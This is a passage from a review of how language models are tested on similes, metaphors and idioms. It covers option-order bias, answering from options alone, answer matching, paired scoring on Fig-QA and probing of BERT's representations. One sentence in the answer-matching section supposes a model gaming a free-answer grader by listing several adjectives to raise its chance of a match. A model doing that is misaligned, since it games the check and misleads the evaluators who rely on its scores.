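The letter format has its own weakness, since a model may prefer certain letters. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023), Zheng, Zhou and colleagues moved the right answer to the same position in every MMLU question. Llama 30B scored 53.1% with the original order, 68.2% with every right answer at A and 41.2% with every right answer at D. GPT-3.5 Turbo ranged from 60.9% at D to 74.2% at C. With every right answer at A, Llama 30B outscored GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had led by 14 points in the original order.

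Zheng and colleagues then tested whether models favour certain letters or certain positions in the list. They measured accuracy separately for questions whose answer was A, B, C or D, and took the standard deviation of the four figures. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU this was 5.5 points. Telling the model that the order was random didn't help, and shuffling the letters, so that B might label the first option, left the figure at 5.1. Removing the letters and having the model write out its chosen option cut it to 1.0, while accuracy hardly changed (67.2% with letters, 66.7% without). So the letters caused most of this model's bias. Some other models still clearly preferred certain positions without any letters.

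*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) gives an example of a model favoring an answer's letter over its content. The researchers asked Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, which type of energy a radiator gives off. With "heat" at A, the model correctly answered A. When they moved "heat" to B, C and D in turn, the model still answered A, though "heat" received between 32% and 44% of the probability each time and the option at A received the rest. The model clearly had some idea of the answer, but its bias toward the letter A was stronger. Testing only the original order would have hidden this bias, because the model's answer was correct.

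Today's strongest models are much less sensitive to the order of the options. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports results on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. Shuffling the options changed GPT-5's score from 98.8% to 98.7%, Claude Opus 4's from 97.9% to 98.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 98.6% to 98.5%. The small models in the same study changed their answers on 25–30% of the items, but about as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong, so their total scores barely moved. A total score can therefore stay stable even when a model is guessing on many items. In *Maya a1* (2026), the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 changed its answer on at most 2.4% of items when the researchers rotated the options, though the three sets had only 58 to 106 items each.

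Order may matter more when a question has no clear answer. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) gave models policy scenarios with the possible responses in random order. On arms-control scenarios with two responses, a model unaffected by order would pick each position about half the time. The GPT model picked one position in 61.8% of its 6,704 runs, Claude did so in 54.7% and Gemini in 50.1%. On another set of two-response questions, all three picked each position almost exactly half the time. These scenarios don't test figurative language, but the item about the baby and the button also has two defensible answers, so order could decide which one a model picks if it rates them equally.

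*Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) covers models that choose from a supplied list of actions or categories. Reordering four options reduced accuracy only slightly, but many systems became much less accurate when ten options were reordered. That is one reason to keep a simile test at four options or fewer.

### Answering without the question

Shuffling the options doesn't help if a model can pick out the right one from its content alone. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four open models the options without the question. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, the model clearly beat the baseline of always choosing the letter that was most often correct. Llama 2 70B scored 58.5% on HellaSwag. People wrote the right answers for that test and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so a difference in style may have revealed the answer.

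One study checked whether the models had memorised the tests by replacing all four options with the right answer, so that only a model that remembered the original letter could reliably choose it. The models scored about as well as the baseline, which makes verbatim memory an unlikely explanation. The study also asked Llama 2 to guess the missing question from the options. In 43 cases the guessed question was answerable and led to the right option, and in 42% of those it meant the same as the original.

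Newer models are better at choosing the right answer without seeing the question. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tested twelve models on 1,000 questions from each of three general tests. All twelve scored well above chance from the options alone, and GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC. Letting the models reason step by step raised these scores in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and test. The researchers also read 180 of the reasoning traces. When a model tried to guess the missing question on ARC, its guess matched the original 83% of the time if it chose the right answer and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one.

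Other successes came from shallow clues. One question asked what would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, and offered a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine, but in its reasoning trace, it picked the engine as the only item not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, Gemini answered incorrectly. A reasoning trace may not reflect how a model reached its answer, although these passed several standard checks.

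A trained classifier can find even more clues. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question. On new items it got 39% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives 10%. It scored 93% on a version of HellaSwag that other researchers had cleaned to remove such clues, and 87% on the original. These results show that the options alone contain clues to the answer, but they don't prove that a model uses those clues when it can also read the question.

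*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), a study of legal questions, tested whether this problem depends on the order of the options. The study hid the text of 400 questions and put the right option in each of the four positions in turn. The average scores of three models stayed within 2.2 points of their scores in the printed order. The models were recognising the right option by its content, which shuffling does not change.

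All these results come from general or legal questions. An options-only test on similes would show how often a model can identify the stock phrase just from a list such as "busy, yellow, idle, messy".

### Free answers and a model that marks them

The most direct way to stop a model from using the answer options is to remove them. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, argue that recognising a good answer and producing one are separate abilities, and that people mostly want chatbots to produce answers. They estimate that at most 7.2% of the requests in one collection of ChatGPT conversations ask the model to judge or compare answers.

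Free answers were hard to mark when Chen and colleagues tested BERT, and they had to rely on a dictionary of synonyms. In the method Chandak and colleagues call answer matching, the model under test answers the question without seeing options, and a second language model decides whether the answer means the same as the one in the key. This is easier than the common practice of having a model judge an answer without a key.

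To compare marking methods, they used Scott's π, a measure of agreement on the same scale as kappa. On difficult mathematics problems, where a program can check free answers exactly, they got these results for one model's answers:

| Method | Agreement with exact marking |
|---|---|
| Cloze scoring of the options | 0.07 |
| Letters, all options shown | 0.26 |
| True-or-false judgement on each option | 0.43 |
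| DeepSeek V3 as a judge, without the key | 0.72 |
| Answer matching by a 1.7-billion-parameter model | 0.97 |
| Answer matching by DeepSeek V3 | 0.98 |

Most of the letter format's errors were questions that the model got right with the options and wrong without them. On questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, answer matching agreed with human markers about as well as the humans agreed with each other. Without options, scores on GPQA-Diamond fell by more than 20 points, the best model in the comparison got 60%, and the ranking of models changed.

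Similes are hard to test with this method. Chandak and colleagues kept only questions that had a single right answer and made sense without their options, which removed more than half. That filter would also remove "Anger is as ___ as fire", which has three common answers. A matching model would accept "unsafe" for "dangerous", but it would still mark "red" wrong if the key were "hot". Chandak and colleagues suggest giving the marker a list of correct answers for questions like this, and the psychologists' norms could provide that list for similes. The marker would also need a rule for a model that lists five adjectives to raise its chance of a match, a kind of gaming that they didn't test.

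### What to check in a multiple-choice result

Readers should check that a study used several option orders, not just one random shuffle. With four options, four rotations put each option in each position once and take a sixth as many runs as all 24 orders. The study should also give the share of items on which the model's answer changed, since the total score can stay the same while many answers flip. Models like BERT don't need to be tested with several orders.

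The main score should be reported with an options-only score, which shows how well the model does when it sees the answer options without the simile. If a model gets 90% with the simile and 60% without it, comparing the 90% with the 25% expected by chance overstates what the simile contributed. When the options-only score is high, researchers need to examine how the model reached its answers. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber also recommend pairs of questions that share the same options but have different answers, so that a model that ignores the question can't get both right. In one of their pairs, the options are "the sun" and "rain". The first question asks what some aerosols block to lower temperatures, and the second asks what increases moisture.

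Researchers should report both cloze and letter scores where the probabilities are available, and name the normalisation rule. Gu and colleagues run both formats and keep the higher score, which is fair to weak and strong models alike, but readers learn more from seeing both scores. Robinson and colleagues report Fig-QA results for both formats and a reordered version, but no options-only score, so it remains unclear how much of its 94% Codex could have scored without reading the metaphor.

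## Paired sentences with opposite meanings

Fig-QA, the test on which Codex reached 94%, consists entirely of pairs of sentences that begin alike but have opposite meanings. For *Testing the Ability of Language Models to Interpret Figurative Language*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2022) collected 10,256 metaphors and similes that crowd workers wrote in pairs. "Her commitment is as sturdy as oak" means that she was committed, and "Her commitment is as sturdy as plywood" means that she wasn't. A model is given each sentence separately and has to choose between the same two readings.

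The format comes from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense that Hector Levesque proposed in 2011. *Back to Square One* (Elazar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses the challenge's best-known example: "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it is too large." Here "it" refers to the trophy, but changing only "large" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase.

Liu and colleagues asked their workers for rare or creative metaphors that were still easy to understand, and showed them three random words in case they got stuck. Three of the authors then checked the results and threw out about 23% of them, including "He was resourceful like toilet paper". The test set has 1,146 sentences, or 573 pairs.

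Many of these sentences already state the property, so the model has to work out whether something as sturdy as plywood is sturdy. In He and colleagues' simile test, it would have to come up with "sturdy" itself. Other pairs leave the property out. For example, a pilot who flies like a ballet dancer flies in a restrained way, and one who flies like a modern dancer flies in a creative way.

### One axis of meaning

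In another pair, a man hustles "like rent was due three days ago" or "like he's a billionaire's son". The options are that he hustles hardcore and that he doesn't hustle at all. Liu and colleagues point out that the second sentence could also mean that he makes money through his father's contacts, but the options rule this reading out because both are about how hard he works. Liu and colleagues also describe a pair that would test the other reading, in which the billionaire's son is contrasted with a single mother working three jobs and the options are about how each makes money.

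Fig-QA avoids the problem of several good answers that arose with anger and fire, because its two readings are opposites and can't both be right. But the options also reveal which aspect of the comparison matters, and finding that aspect is a large part of interpreting a metaphor. A model that connects the metaphor with the father's contacts gets no credit for it, and might even choose "hustles hardcore", since using contacts to make money is a kind of hustling. Partly for this reason, Liu and colleagues also had GPT-3 write its own interpretations.

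### Choosing the reading and choosing the phrase

Call the two phrases x₁ and x₂ and their correct readings y₁ and y₂. P(x, y) is the probability that a left-to-right model gives to a text made up of a phrase followed by a reading. The forward score measures whether the model picks the right reading for a phrase:

forward(y₁ | x₁) = P(x₁, y₁) ÷ [P(x₁, y₁) + P(x₁, y₂)]

The backward score measures whether it picks the right phrase for a reading:

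backward(x₁ | y₁) = P(x₁, y₁) ÷ [P(x₁, y₁) + P(x₂, y₁)]

An answer counts as correct if its score is above 0.5. Liu and colleagues normalise the probabilities for length. The numbers in this example are invented and in arbitrary units.

| Phrase | Followed by "She was committed" | Followed by "She was uncommitted" |
|---|---|---|
| Her commitment is as sturdy as oak | 60 | 15 |
| Her commitment is as sturdy as plywood | 12 | 4 |

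The forward score compares the numbers within a row. For oak, the right reading gets 60 ÷ 75, or 0.80. For plywood, it gets 4 ÷ 16, or 0.25, so the model answers "committed" both times and gets one of the two right. Replacing oak with plywood lowers the odds of "committed" from 4:1 to 3:1, which is the right direction but not enough to change the answer.

The backward score compares the numbers within a column, and this model picks oak both times. Texts about oak have a higher total than texts about plywood because "sturdy as oak" is the more familiar phrase. That familiarity strongly affects the backward score, but it affects the forward score only slightly, through length normalisation, because both texts there contain the same phrase.

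Without extra training, GPT-2 got 53.93% of the test items right in the forward direction, and Davinci, the largest GPT-3 model, got 68.41%. Backward scores were lower. Curie, the next largest GPT-3 model, got 65.35% forward and 58.46% backward, and GPT-2 fell to 52.18%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Liu and colleagues conclude that models are worse at choosing a phrase to fit a literal meaning than at the reverse. The familiarity of the phrases could explain at least part of the difference.

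Humans scored 94.42%. Ten volunteers answered about 115 items each, with the two halves of each pair separated. The best model, RoBERTa, scored 90.32% after training on about 8,000 similar items. It had an advantage over the GPT models because it saw the right and wrong readings together in training, while they saw only the right one. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair.

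### Readings that were likelier from the start

The model in the invented example prefers "committed" whatever the phrase, and the real models often did the same. Liu and colleagues measured the probability of each reading on its own (the answer prior) and after the metaphor, then computed the rank correlation between the two. This correlation is 1 if both put the readings in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

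| Model | As it comes | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| GPT-neo | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| GPT-3 | 0.74 | 0.42 |

A model that understood every metaphor would give a high probability to the right reading even when that reading was unlikely at the start, so its correlation would be close to zero. GPT-2's correlation was 0.81, so its preferences after reading the metaphor were mostly the ones it started with. Fine-tuning made the models depend less on their initial preferences. GPT-3 showed the largest reduction of the three, and also the largest gain in accuracy.

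The neutral-frame correction, which raised Codex's Fig-QA score, divides out the answer prior. In the example, if the odds of "committed" were 3.5 to 1 in a neutral frame, then 4 to 1 after "oak" would count as evidence for "committed" and 3 to 1 after "plywood" as evidence against it. The model would then get both items right without any change in its original probabilities.

### Credit only for both halves

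Paired scoring gives a point only if a model answers both sentences of a pair correctly. A model that ignores the figure of speech gives the same answer to both sentences, and exactly one of those answers is right, so it gets 50% of the items and 0% of the pairs. A model that guesses at random also gets 50% of the items on average, but it gets 25% of the pairs. The two models have the same ordinary accuracy, so only paired scoring distinguishes them.

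Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) report in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that several systems had passed 90% on the challenge by 2019. Elazar and colleagues proposed scoring Winograd sentences in pairs. They tested RoBERTa-large after training it on a large set of similar sentences, and it got 89.71% of the single sentences right and 79.41% of the pairs.

A little algebra relates the two numbers. Let a be the share of items answered correctly, b the share of pairs with both answers right and c the share with both wrong. The remaining pairs have one right answer each, so

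a = b + (1 − b − c) ÷ 2, and therefore b = 2a − 1 + c

RoBERTa-large got 89.71% of the sentences right and both sentences right in 79.42% of the pairs, so it never got both wrong. Each of its mistakes came from choosing the same answer, such as the trophy, in both versions.

When Elazar and colleagues deleted both candidates from the sentences, leaving fragments such as "doesn't fit into because it is too large", the model still got 40.35% of the pairs right, well above the 25% expected by chance. Paired scoring therefore makes clues less useful without removing them all. As Elazar and colleagues note, the model can get both halves of a pair right if each contains its own clue.

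A model can answer some Fig-QA questions from the vehicle of the comparison alone. In one pair, a new mattress is as comfortable as sleeping on a cloud or as sleeping on rocks outside. A model that associates clouds with comfort and rocks with discomfort can answer both correctly without using the word "mattress". A partial-input test that showed only the vehicle would measure how often this works, but Liu and colleagues don't report one.

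*Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (2024), a test of basic world knowledge, also pairs two contexts with two target sentences in each item. The model must prefer each target in its own context, so it can't get both right by always choosing the target that is more plausible on its own.

### Paired scores that don't match the item scores

Liu and colleagues give paired scores in an appendix and write that performance plummeted for the left-to-right models. Curie got 17.4% of the pairs right, fine-tuned RoBERTa got 80.4% and people got 89.7%.

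Curie's paired score of 17.4% can't come from the same run as its forward score of 65.35%, which is 749 of 1,146 items. A paired score of 17.4% means 100 of the 573 pairs were fully right, giving 200 right answers. The other 473 pairs can add at most one each, for a total of 673. By the formula above, 749 right answers require at least 30.7% of the pairs to be fully right. Missing pairs don't seem to explain the mismatch, because GPT-2's two paired scores, 6.63% and 5.06%, match 38 and 29 out of 573.

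The next table gives the lowest paired score possible for each item score. All numbers are percentages, and the fine-tuned models were trained on the smaller of two training sets.

| Model | Forward items | Lowest possible pairs | Backward items | Lowest possible pairs | Reported pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 53.93 | 7.9 | 52.18 | 4.4 | 6.63 |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 54.80 | 9.6 | 52.00 | 4.0 | 5.06 |
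| GPT-neo | 56.89 | 13.8 | 54.36 | 8.7 | 10.3 |
| GPT-neo, fine-tuned | 69.98 | 40.0 | 63.44 | 26.9 | 10.3 |
| GPT-3 Curie | 65.35 | 30.7 | 58.46 | 16.9 | 17.4 |
| GPT-3 Curie, fine-tuned | 79.04 | 58.1 | 74.83 | 49.7 | 50.0 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 83.16 | 66.3 | – | – | 70.6 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 89.22 | 78.4 | – | – | 80.4 |
| People | 94.42 | 88.8 | – | – | 89.7 |

The paired scores in all six GPT rows are below the minimum that the forward scores allow. The other three rows don't have this problem. Five of the six GPT rows fit the backward scores, at 0.3 to 2.3 points above the minimum those scores allow. The sixth, fine-tuned GPT-neo, doesn't fit, but its score of 10.3 is the same as the one in the row above, which may be a copying mistake. The paired scores for the GPT models most likely come from the backward task. Liu and colleagues don't say this, and note only that the paired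 results are from a single run.

If that is right, Curie's 17.4% isn't comparable to RoBERTa's 80.4% or the human 89.7%, because Curie was doing a harder task. Its forward paired score was at least 30.7%, and probably not much higher if it rarely got both sentences in a pair wrong, as seems to have happened in the backward direction. That would still be poor, since random guessing gets 25%. The finding about the answer prior doesn't depend on the paired scores.

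### Sarcasm, culture and human mistakes

Both people and models had trouble with what Liu and colleagues call sarcastic metaphors, which are ironic similes like "clear as mud". One example is "the girl was as bubbly as still water", which means that she was bland. A reader who relies on word association will connect "bubbly" with "vivacious" and miss the irony. The paired format encourages these similes because a worker who has written one sentence with a good example of a property can most easily write the opposite by using something that lacks it.

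People got 64 items wrong, and the fine-tuned Curie missed 13 of them, which Liu and colleagues describe as little overlap. Curie was wrong on about a fifth of all items, so about 12 or 13 shared mistakes would be expected even if its errors were unrelated to the human ones. The items people found hard were apparently no harder than average for Curie. People mostly made mistakes on rare words and unfamiliar cultural references, whereas Curie took "The ball is a big red sun" to mean that the ball is small.

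About 17% of the test items need cultural knowledge, for example that the 2019 film of *Cats* was a disaster. People got 90.0% of these right, compared with 95.4% of the items about everyday objects. RoBERTa got 83.7% and 91.2%, respectively. The workers all lived in the United States, so the answer key reflects what Americans know.

Kabra, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-lingual and Multi-cultural Figurative Language Understanding*, show that the correct reading can depend on the reader's culture. An American worker wrote "it's as classic as pancakes for breakfast" to mean "very classic", but most people in Japan don't think of pancakes as a traditional breakfast, so "not classic" would be a better reading for them. Kabra and colleagues machine-translated Fig-QA items into French, Hindi and Japanese and judged 100 in each language. Apart from mistranslations, between 17% and 20% didn't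 make sense in the other culture. They then had native speakers write 6,366 new expressions in seven languages, using the same paired format.

### Fig-QA after GPT-3

Ichien, Stamenković and Holyoak (2023), in *Large Language Model Displays Emergent Ability to Interpret Novel Literary Metaphors*, gave GPT-4 the Fig-QA test items, with the two readings labelled A and B and no worked examples. It got 91.27% right. On another 3.35% it replied that neither reading was a direct interpretation, which Ichien and colleagues counted as wrong. When it chose a reading, it was right 94.4% of the time, the same as the human volunteers. The paper reports no paired score, but the formula gives at least 82.5%, even with the refusals counted as mistakes. The model's training data ended in September 2021, before Fig-QA appeared, so it is unlikely to have memorised the answers. This reasoning does not apply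 to later models, because the test has been public since 2022.

*Probing Semantic Alignment, Lexical Invariance, and Syntactic Influence in LLM Metaphor Processing* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports much lower scores. Ye and colleagues added two paraphrases of the wrong reading to each item, for a total of four options. For "This blanket is as insulating as a wet tissue", one option says that the blanket doesn't keep the speaker warm and the other three say that it does. Seven models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, scored between 46% and 52%. These scores are about twice the 25% expected from guessing among four options, although Ye and colleagues call them near chance.

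These scores probably don't measure how well the models understand metaphors. GPT-4 scored 91% when choosing between two readings in Ichien and colleagues' test and 51% here, although a model that can reject one wrong reading should also be able to reject two paraphrases of it. The way the items were written may be responsible. For example, if both halves of a pair shared one list of options, one half would have three options with the right meaning, and only one of them would count as correct. That alone could lower a good model's score to about 50%.

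Neither study scores pairs, and neither does *Metaphor and Large Language Models*, which turns Fig-QA into an inference test. The best evidence on how newer models handle contrasting sentences comes from work on idioms.

### The same idiom in two contexts

Many idioms also have a literal meaning, so a tester can keep the phrase fixed and change only the context. Older collections often changed the phrase too. "He kicked the tin bucket angrily" can only be literal because the idiom doesn't allow "tin", so a model can classify it correctly without considering the context. In *Rolling the DICE on Idiomaticity*, Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2024) kept the wording of 402 English idioms unchanged and asked models whether each use was literal or figurative. They took the figurative sentences from existing collections and had GPT-4 write the literal ones, which linguistics experts then checked.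 For example, "against the grain" appears in a sentence about sanding wood and in one about a reluctant decision.

Mi and colleagues report the share of sentences each model labels correctly and a stricter score, which counts an idiom only if the model labels all the sentences containing it correctly, in both senses. GPT-4o scored 84.3% on the first measure and 48.6% on the second, and Llama 3.1 405B scored 88.5% and 60.4%. Mi and colleagues take the drop as a sign that the models don't use context well.

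Most of the drop comes from requiring a model to get every sentence for an idiom right. There are about five sentences per idiom, and a model that gets each one right 84.3% of the time, independently of the others, gets all five right only 43% of the time. For 88.5%, the figure is 54%. Both models did somewhat better than that, so their mistakes cluster on certain idioms. The strict score is useful for comparing models, but it falls as the number of sentences per idiom rises, so it shouldn't be compared with a score for pairs.

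Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages*, ask models what an idiom means instead of how to label it. Their test has 2,278 idioms in 18 languages other than English. The four answer options are the figurative meaning, the literal meaning and a wrong version of each. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in Chinese, Japanese and Russian, the three languages with the most training text.

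| Model | Figurative contexts | Literal contexts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97.0 | 35.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6 | 40.2 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 79.4 | 67.0 |

GPT-5.2 averages 66% here but strongly prefers the figurative meaning, scoring 97.0% on the figurative halves and 35.2% on the literal ones. Almheiri and colleagues don't give paired scores, but nearly all the idioms in these languages have both halves, so the model must have got both right between roughly 32.2% (97.0 + 35.2 − 100) and 35.2% (its literal score) of the time, or about a third.

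Almheiri and colleagues also asked the models what each idiom means without any context, offering only the figurative and the literal meaning. This is equivalent to measuring the answer prior. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the figurative meaning 79 percentage points more often than the literal one, and GPT-5.2 chose it 55 points more often. Mixtral, an older and weaker model, had almost no preference, and it had the highest accuracy on literal contexts across all the languages. The pattern resembles the one in GPT-2 and GPT-3, except that the prior here comes from the idiom rather than the wording of the answer.

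The test may be part of the problem. Almheiri and colleagues wrote the options to go with short dialogues and then reused them for single sentences, and warn that the literal option doesn't always fit the sentence, especially in Japanese. On a sample from nine languages, native speakers averaged 94% and the best commercial model in each language averaged 81%, so most items are answerable. But that sample contains no Chinese, which supplies almost half of the contexts behind the 35.2%.

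Another design needs no answer key. *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (2025) puts a literal or a figurative context before each of 245 ambiguous idioms and measures the probabilities the model gives to possible next words. After "kick the bucket", high probabilities for words such as "old" and "sick" suggest that the model has taken the phrase figuratively, while "angry" and "mad" suggest a literal reading. The probabilities show how much each context affects the model's predictions, even when the effect is too small to change its answer.

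## Familiar phrases, new metaphors and nonsense

A model that explains "kick the bucket" as "die" must have learned the phrase's meaning, because nothing about kicking or buckets suggests it. Similes are harder to judge, because a model can arrive at "slow" either by recalling "as slow as a snail" or by working out the comparison. Some researchers test directly for memorised phrases. Others look at the probabilities the model gives to whole sentences, or at the numbers it computes internally, instead of asking it questions.

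### Phrases learned by heart

In *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*, Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022) set two conditions for a correct completion to be good evidence of recall. The phrase must have only one right ending in any context, and no shorter part of it may be enough to predict that ending. "Crying over spilt ___" meets both conditions, because someone going by meaning might say "wine" or "juice" and only someone who remembers the phrase would say "milk". "It's raining cats and ___" does not, because "cats" is enough to suggest "dogs". Removing such cases and all idioms of fewer than four words left 814 English idioms, less than half of the original collection.

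BERT-base completed 28.3% of these, BERT-large 37.5% and the large version of GPT-2 48.2%. Even the larger BERT failed on most of them.

Most similes fail the criteria because they have more than one plausible ending. "The old lady walks as slow as a ___" can end in "snail" or "tortoise", and even "as dead as a ___" can end in "doornail" or "dodo". A model that answers a simile test correctly may therefore be recalling the phrase, but the correct answer can't show that it is.

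Haviv and colleagues also worked out which word each layer of the model would predict if the computation stopped there. When the model completed an idiom correctly, the right word ranked first in the early layers with a very low probability, and that probability jumped above 0.6 in the last few layers. For other idioms and for ordinary Wikipedia text, the final probability was about 0.2. Disabling parts of the early layers often changed the answer, but disabling parts of the upper layers rarely did. *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* also finds that models retrieve an idiom's figurative meaning in the early layers.

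This pattern might help to identify recalled similes, but the idioms labelled "memorised" are the ones the model got right. They differ from the others because the model predicted them correctly and confidently, as well as because it remembered them. The comparison lacks a control set of confident, correct predictions that the model couldn't have memorised.

Kim, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization or Reasoning?*, used a similar completion test to sort idioms in six languages into those a model could finish and those it couldn't. The model then had to pick each idiom's meaning from five options, and it got credit only if it was right in three different orders. In English, GPT-4o scored 96.4% on the idioms it could finish and 90.4% on the rest. For Qwen2.5 32B, the scores were 93.4% and 77.6%. Being able to recite a phrase helps, then, but models often pick the right meaning without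 it. (They may still have read that meaning in a dictionary.)

Kim and colleagues think the models also reason from an idiom's parts. They had each model rate, from 1 to 5, how far the meaning of an idiom follows from its words. GPT-4o's English ratings averaged 2.69 for idioms it had answered correctly and 2.09 for the others. This is weak evidence, because the model was given the meaning when it rated the idiom, and a phrase can seem transparent just because it is familiar. Almheiri and colleagues tried to isolate reasoning by supplying both a context and the idiom's meaning in English. The commercial models were nearly perfect on this test, but they only had to match a meaning they had been given.

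### Searching the training text

A more direct check is to look for the test items in the text that the model learned from. The method in *Infini-gram mini* (2025) cuts an item into overlapping strings of 50 characters, with a new string starting at each word, and computes the share of strings that occur in the training text:

η = strings found at least once ÷ all strings

An item counts as clean if η is below 20%, dirty if it is 80% or more, and suspicious in between. This test can't work for a short simile such as "The old lady walks as slow as a snail", which has 37 characters and so contains no string of 50. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) points out the same problem with matching runs of eight words, and adds that the search can miss a rephrased sentence.

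*WinoWhat* (2025) describes a search that tolerates small changes to a sentence. For each of 1,267 Winograd-style sentences, the researchers found the longest run of words that occurs in a public training collection, extracted the passages around it, and asked OpenAI's o1 model whether they contained the whole sentence. They skipped runs that occurred more than 100 times, which is sensible for finding copied test items but would discard most stock similes.

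Companies rarely publish their training text, so Balepur and colleagues searched the web instead. On their validation questions, web searches identified exposed items more accurately than exact searches of public collections did.

A model may never have seen He and colleagues' sentence about Johan and the deer but may have read "as fast as a deer" many times, which a search for copied test items would miss. A tester would have to count the phrase itself, which is possible for some models. Momen and Zarrieß (2026), in *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty*, counted single words in the training text of Pythia, a family of models with public training data, at 154 stages of training. The same could be done for phrases such as "slow as a snail".

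*CLIX* (2025) uses a simpler check for idioms, comparing the quality of GPT's and Llama's explanations with the number of Google results for each idiom. It found no clear improvement in the explanations as the number of results rose. This is weak evidence against the models relying on recall, though search results are a rough measure of what a model has read.

### Metaphors against nonsense

A model that has only learned familiar phrases should score a new metaphor no higher than nonsense. Pedinotti, Di Palma and colleagues (2021) tested this with BERT in *A howling success or a working sea?* They collected 47 conventional metaphors, mostly from large text collections, and 53 creative ones from psychology experiments, poems and the web, and matched each with a literal sentence and a nonsense sentence of the same structure. For "I could almost taste victory", the literal sentence is "I can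 taste ginger in this cake" and the nonsense one is "I could almost wash victory".

Twenty English speakers rated how meaningful the 300 sentences were, from 1 to 7. For BERT, Pedinotti and colleagues used the pseudo-log-likelihood, the method of Salazar and colleagues that masks each token in turn:

PLL(W) = log P(w₁ | W without w₁) + log P(w₂ | W without w₂) + ... + log P(wₙ | W without wₙ)

W is the sentence and w₁ to wₙ are its tokens. A score closer to zero means that the sentence is more probable under BERT. The table gives the averages.

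| Type of sentence | People (1 to 7) | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 5.45 | −3.01 | −3.04 |
| Conventional metaphor | 4.86 | −3.62 | −3.46 |
| Creative metaphor | 3.69 | −4.10 | −4.04 |
| Nonsense | 2.70 | −4.96 | −4.93 |

BERT puts the four types in the same order as people do. The gap between creative metaphors and nonsense is statistically significant (p < 0.003), but the gaps between literal sentences and conventional metaphors, and between conventional and creative metaphors, are not. People's ratings differed significantly between all four types.

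These averages are too close to zero for the scores to be sums over tokens. If a nine-token sentence had a total of −4.10, BERT would have given its hidden tokens a typical probability of 63%, which is far too high for lines of poetry. Pedinotti and colleagues probably divided each score by the number of tokens. If so, −4.10 corresponds to about 1.7% per token and −4.96 to about 0.7%.

The rank correlation between BERT's scores and people's ratings was 0.504 for the base model and 0.496 for the large one, which accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the rankings. The correlation covers sentences of every type, so part of it comes from the easy contrast between literal sentences and nonsense, and it doesn't show that BERT can tell a good creative metaphor from a poor one.

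Still, BERT prefers new metaphors to nonsense. Pedinotti and colleagues think that BERT has probably seen few of the creative metaphors, and suggest that it extends patterns from more common phrases. For example, having seen "whispering wind" could help it with "The sea whispered on the sand". If so, BERT has learned something more general than a list of phrases. A simpler possibility is that the words in the metaphors appear near each other more often than the words in the nonsense sentences do. "Victory" often appears near "taste" and seldom near "wash", so BERT could prefer "taste victory" without understanding what it means.

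A higher probability for a metaphor than for nonsense shows that the model is sensitive to whether the words fit together, but not which meaning it would give them. BERT gave "A smile is an ambassador" a score of −6.02 and "A smile is a fishing man" −6.89. Someone could rank the two this way whether they took the first sentence to mean that smiles convey goodwill or that smiles work in embassies. Testing interpretation requires keeping the metaphor fixed and comparing different meanings, as Fig-QA does. A low probability isn't evidence of misunderstanding either, since a creative metaphor is supposed to be unexpected.

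### The landmark method

In their second experiment, Pedinotti and colleagues looked for the meaning of metaphors in BERT's internal representations. They adapted a method published in 2000 by the psychologist Walter Kintsch. It compares a metaphor with two sets of words called landmarks, one related to its figurative sense and the other to its literal sense. For "A smile is an ambassador", the figurative landmarks are "message", "confident" and "express", and the literal ones are "official", "embassy" and "envoy".

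At every layer, BERT represents each word in a sentence as a vector, which is a list of numbers. Pedinotti and colleagues added up the vectors of the words in the metaphor. To get a vector for each landmark, they ran a dictionary example sentence containing it through BERT. They then averaged the landmark vectors in each set. An item counted as correct if the metaphor's vector was closer, by cosine similarity, to the average for the figurative set.

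The best layer of BERT-base (layer 10) got 61% right and the best layer of BERT-large (layer 20) got 63%. GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context, got 47%.

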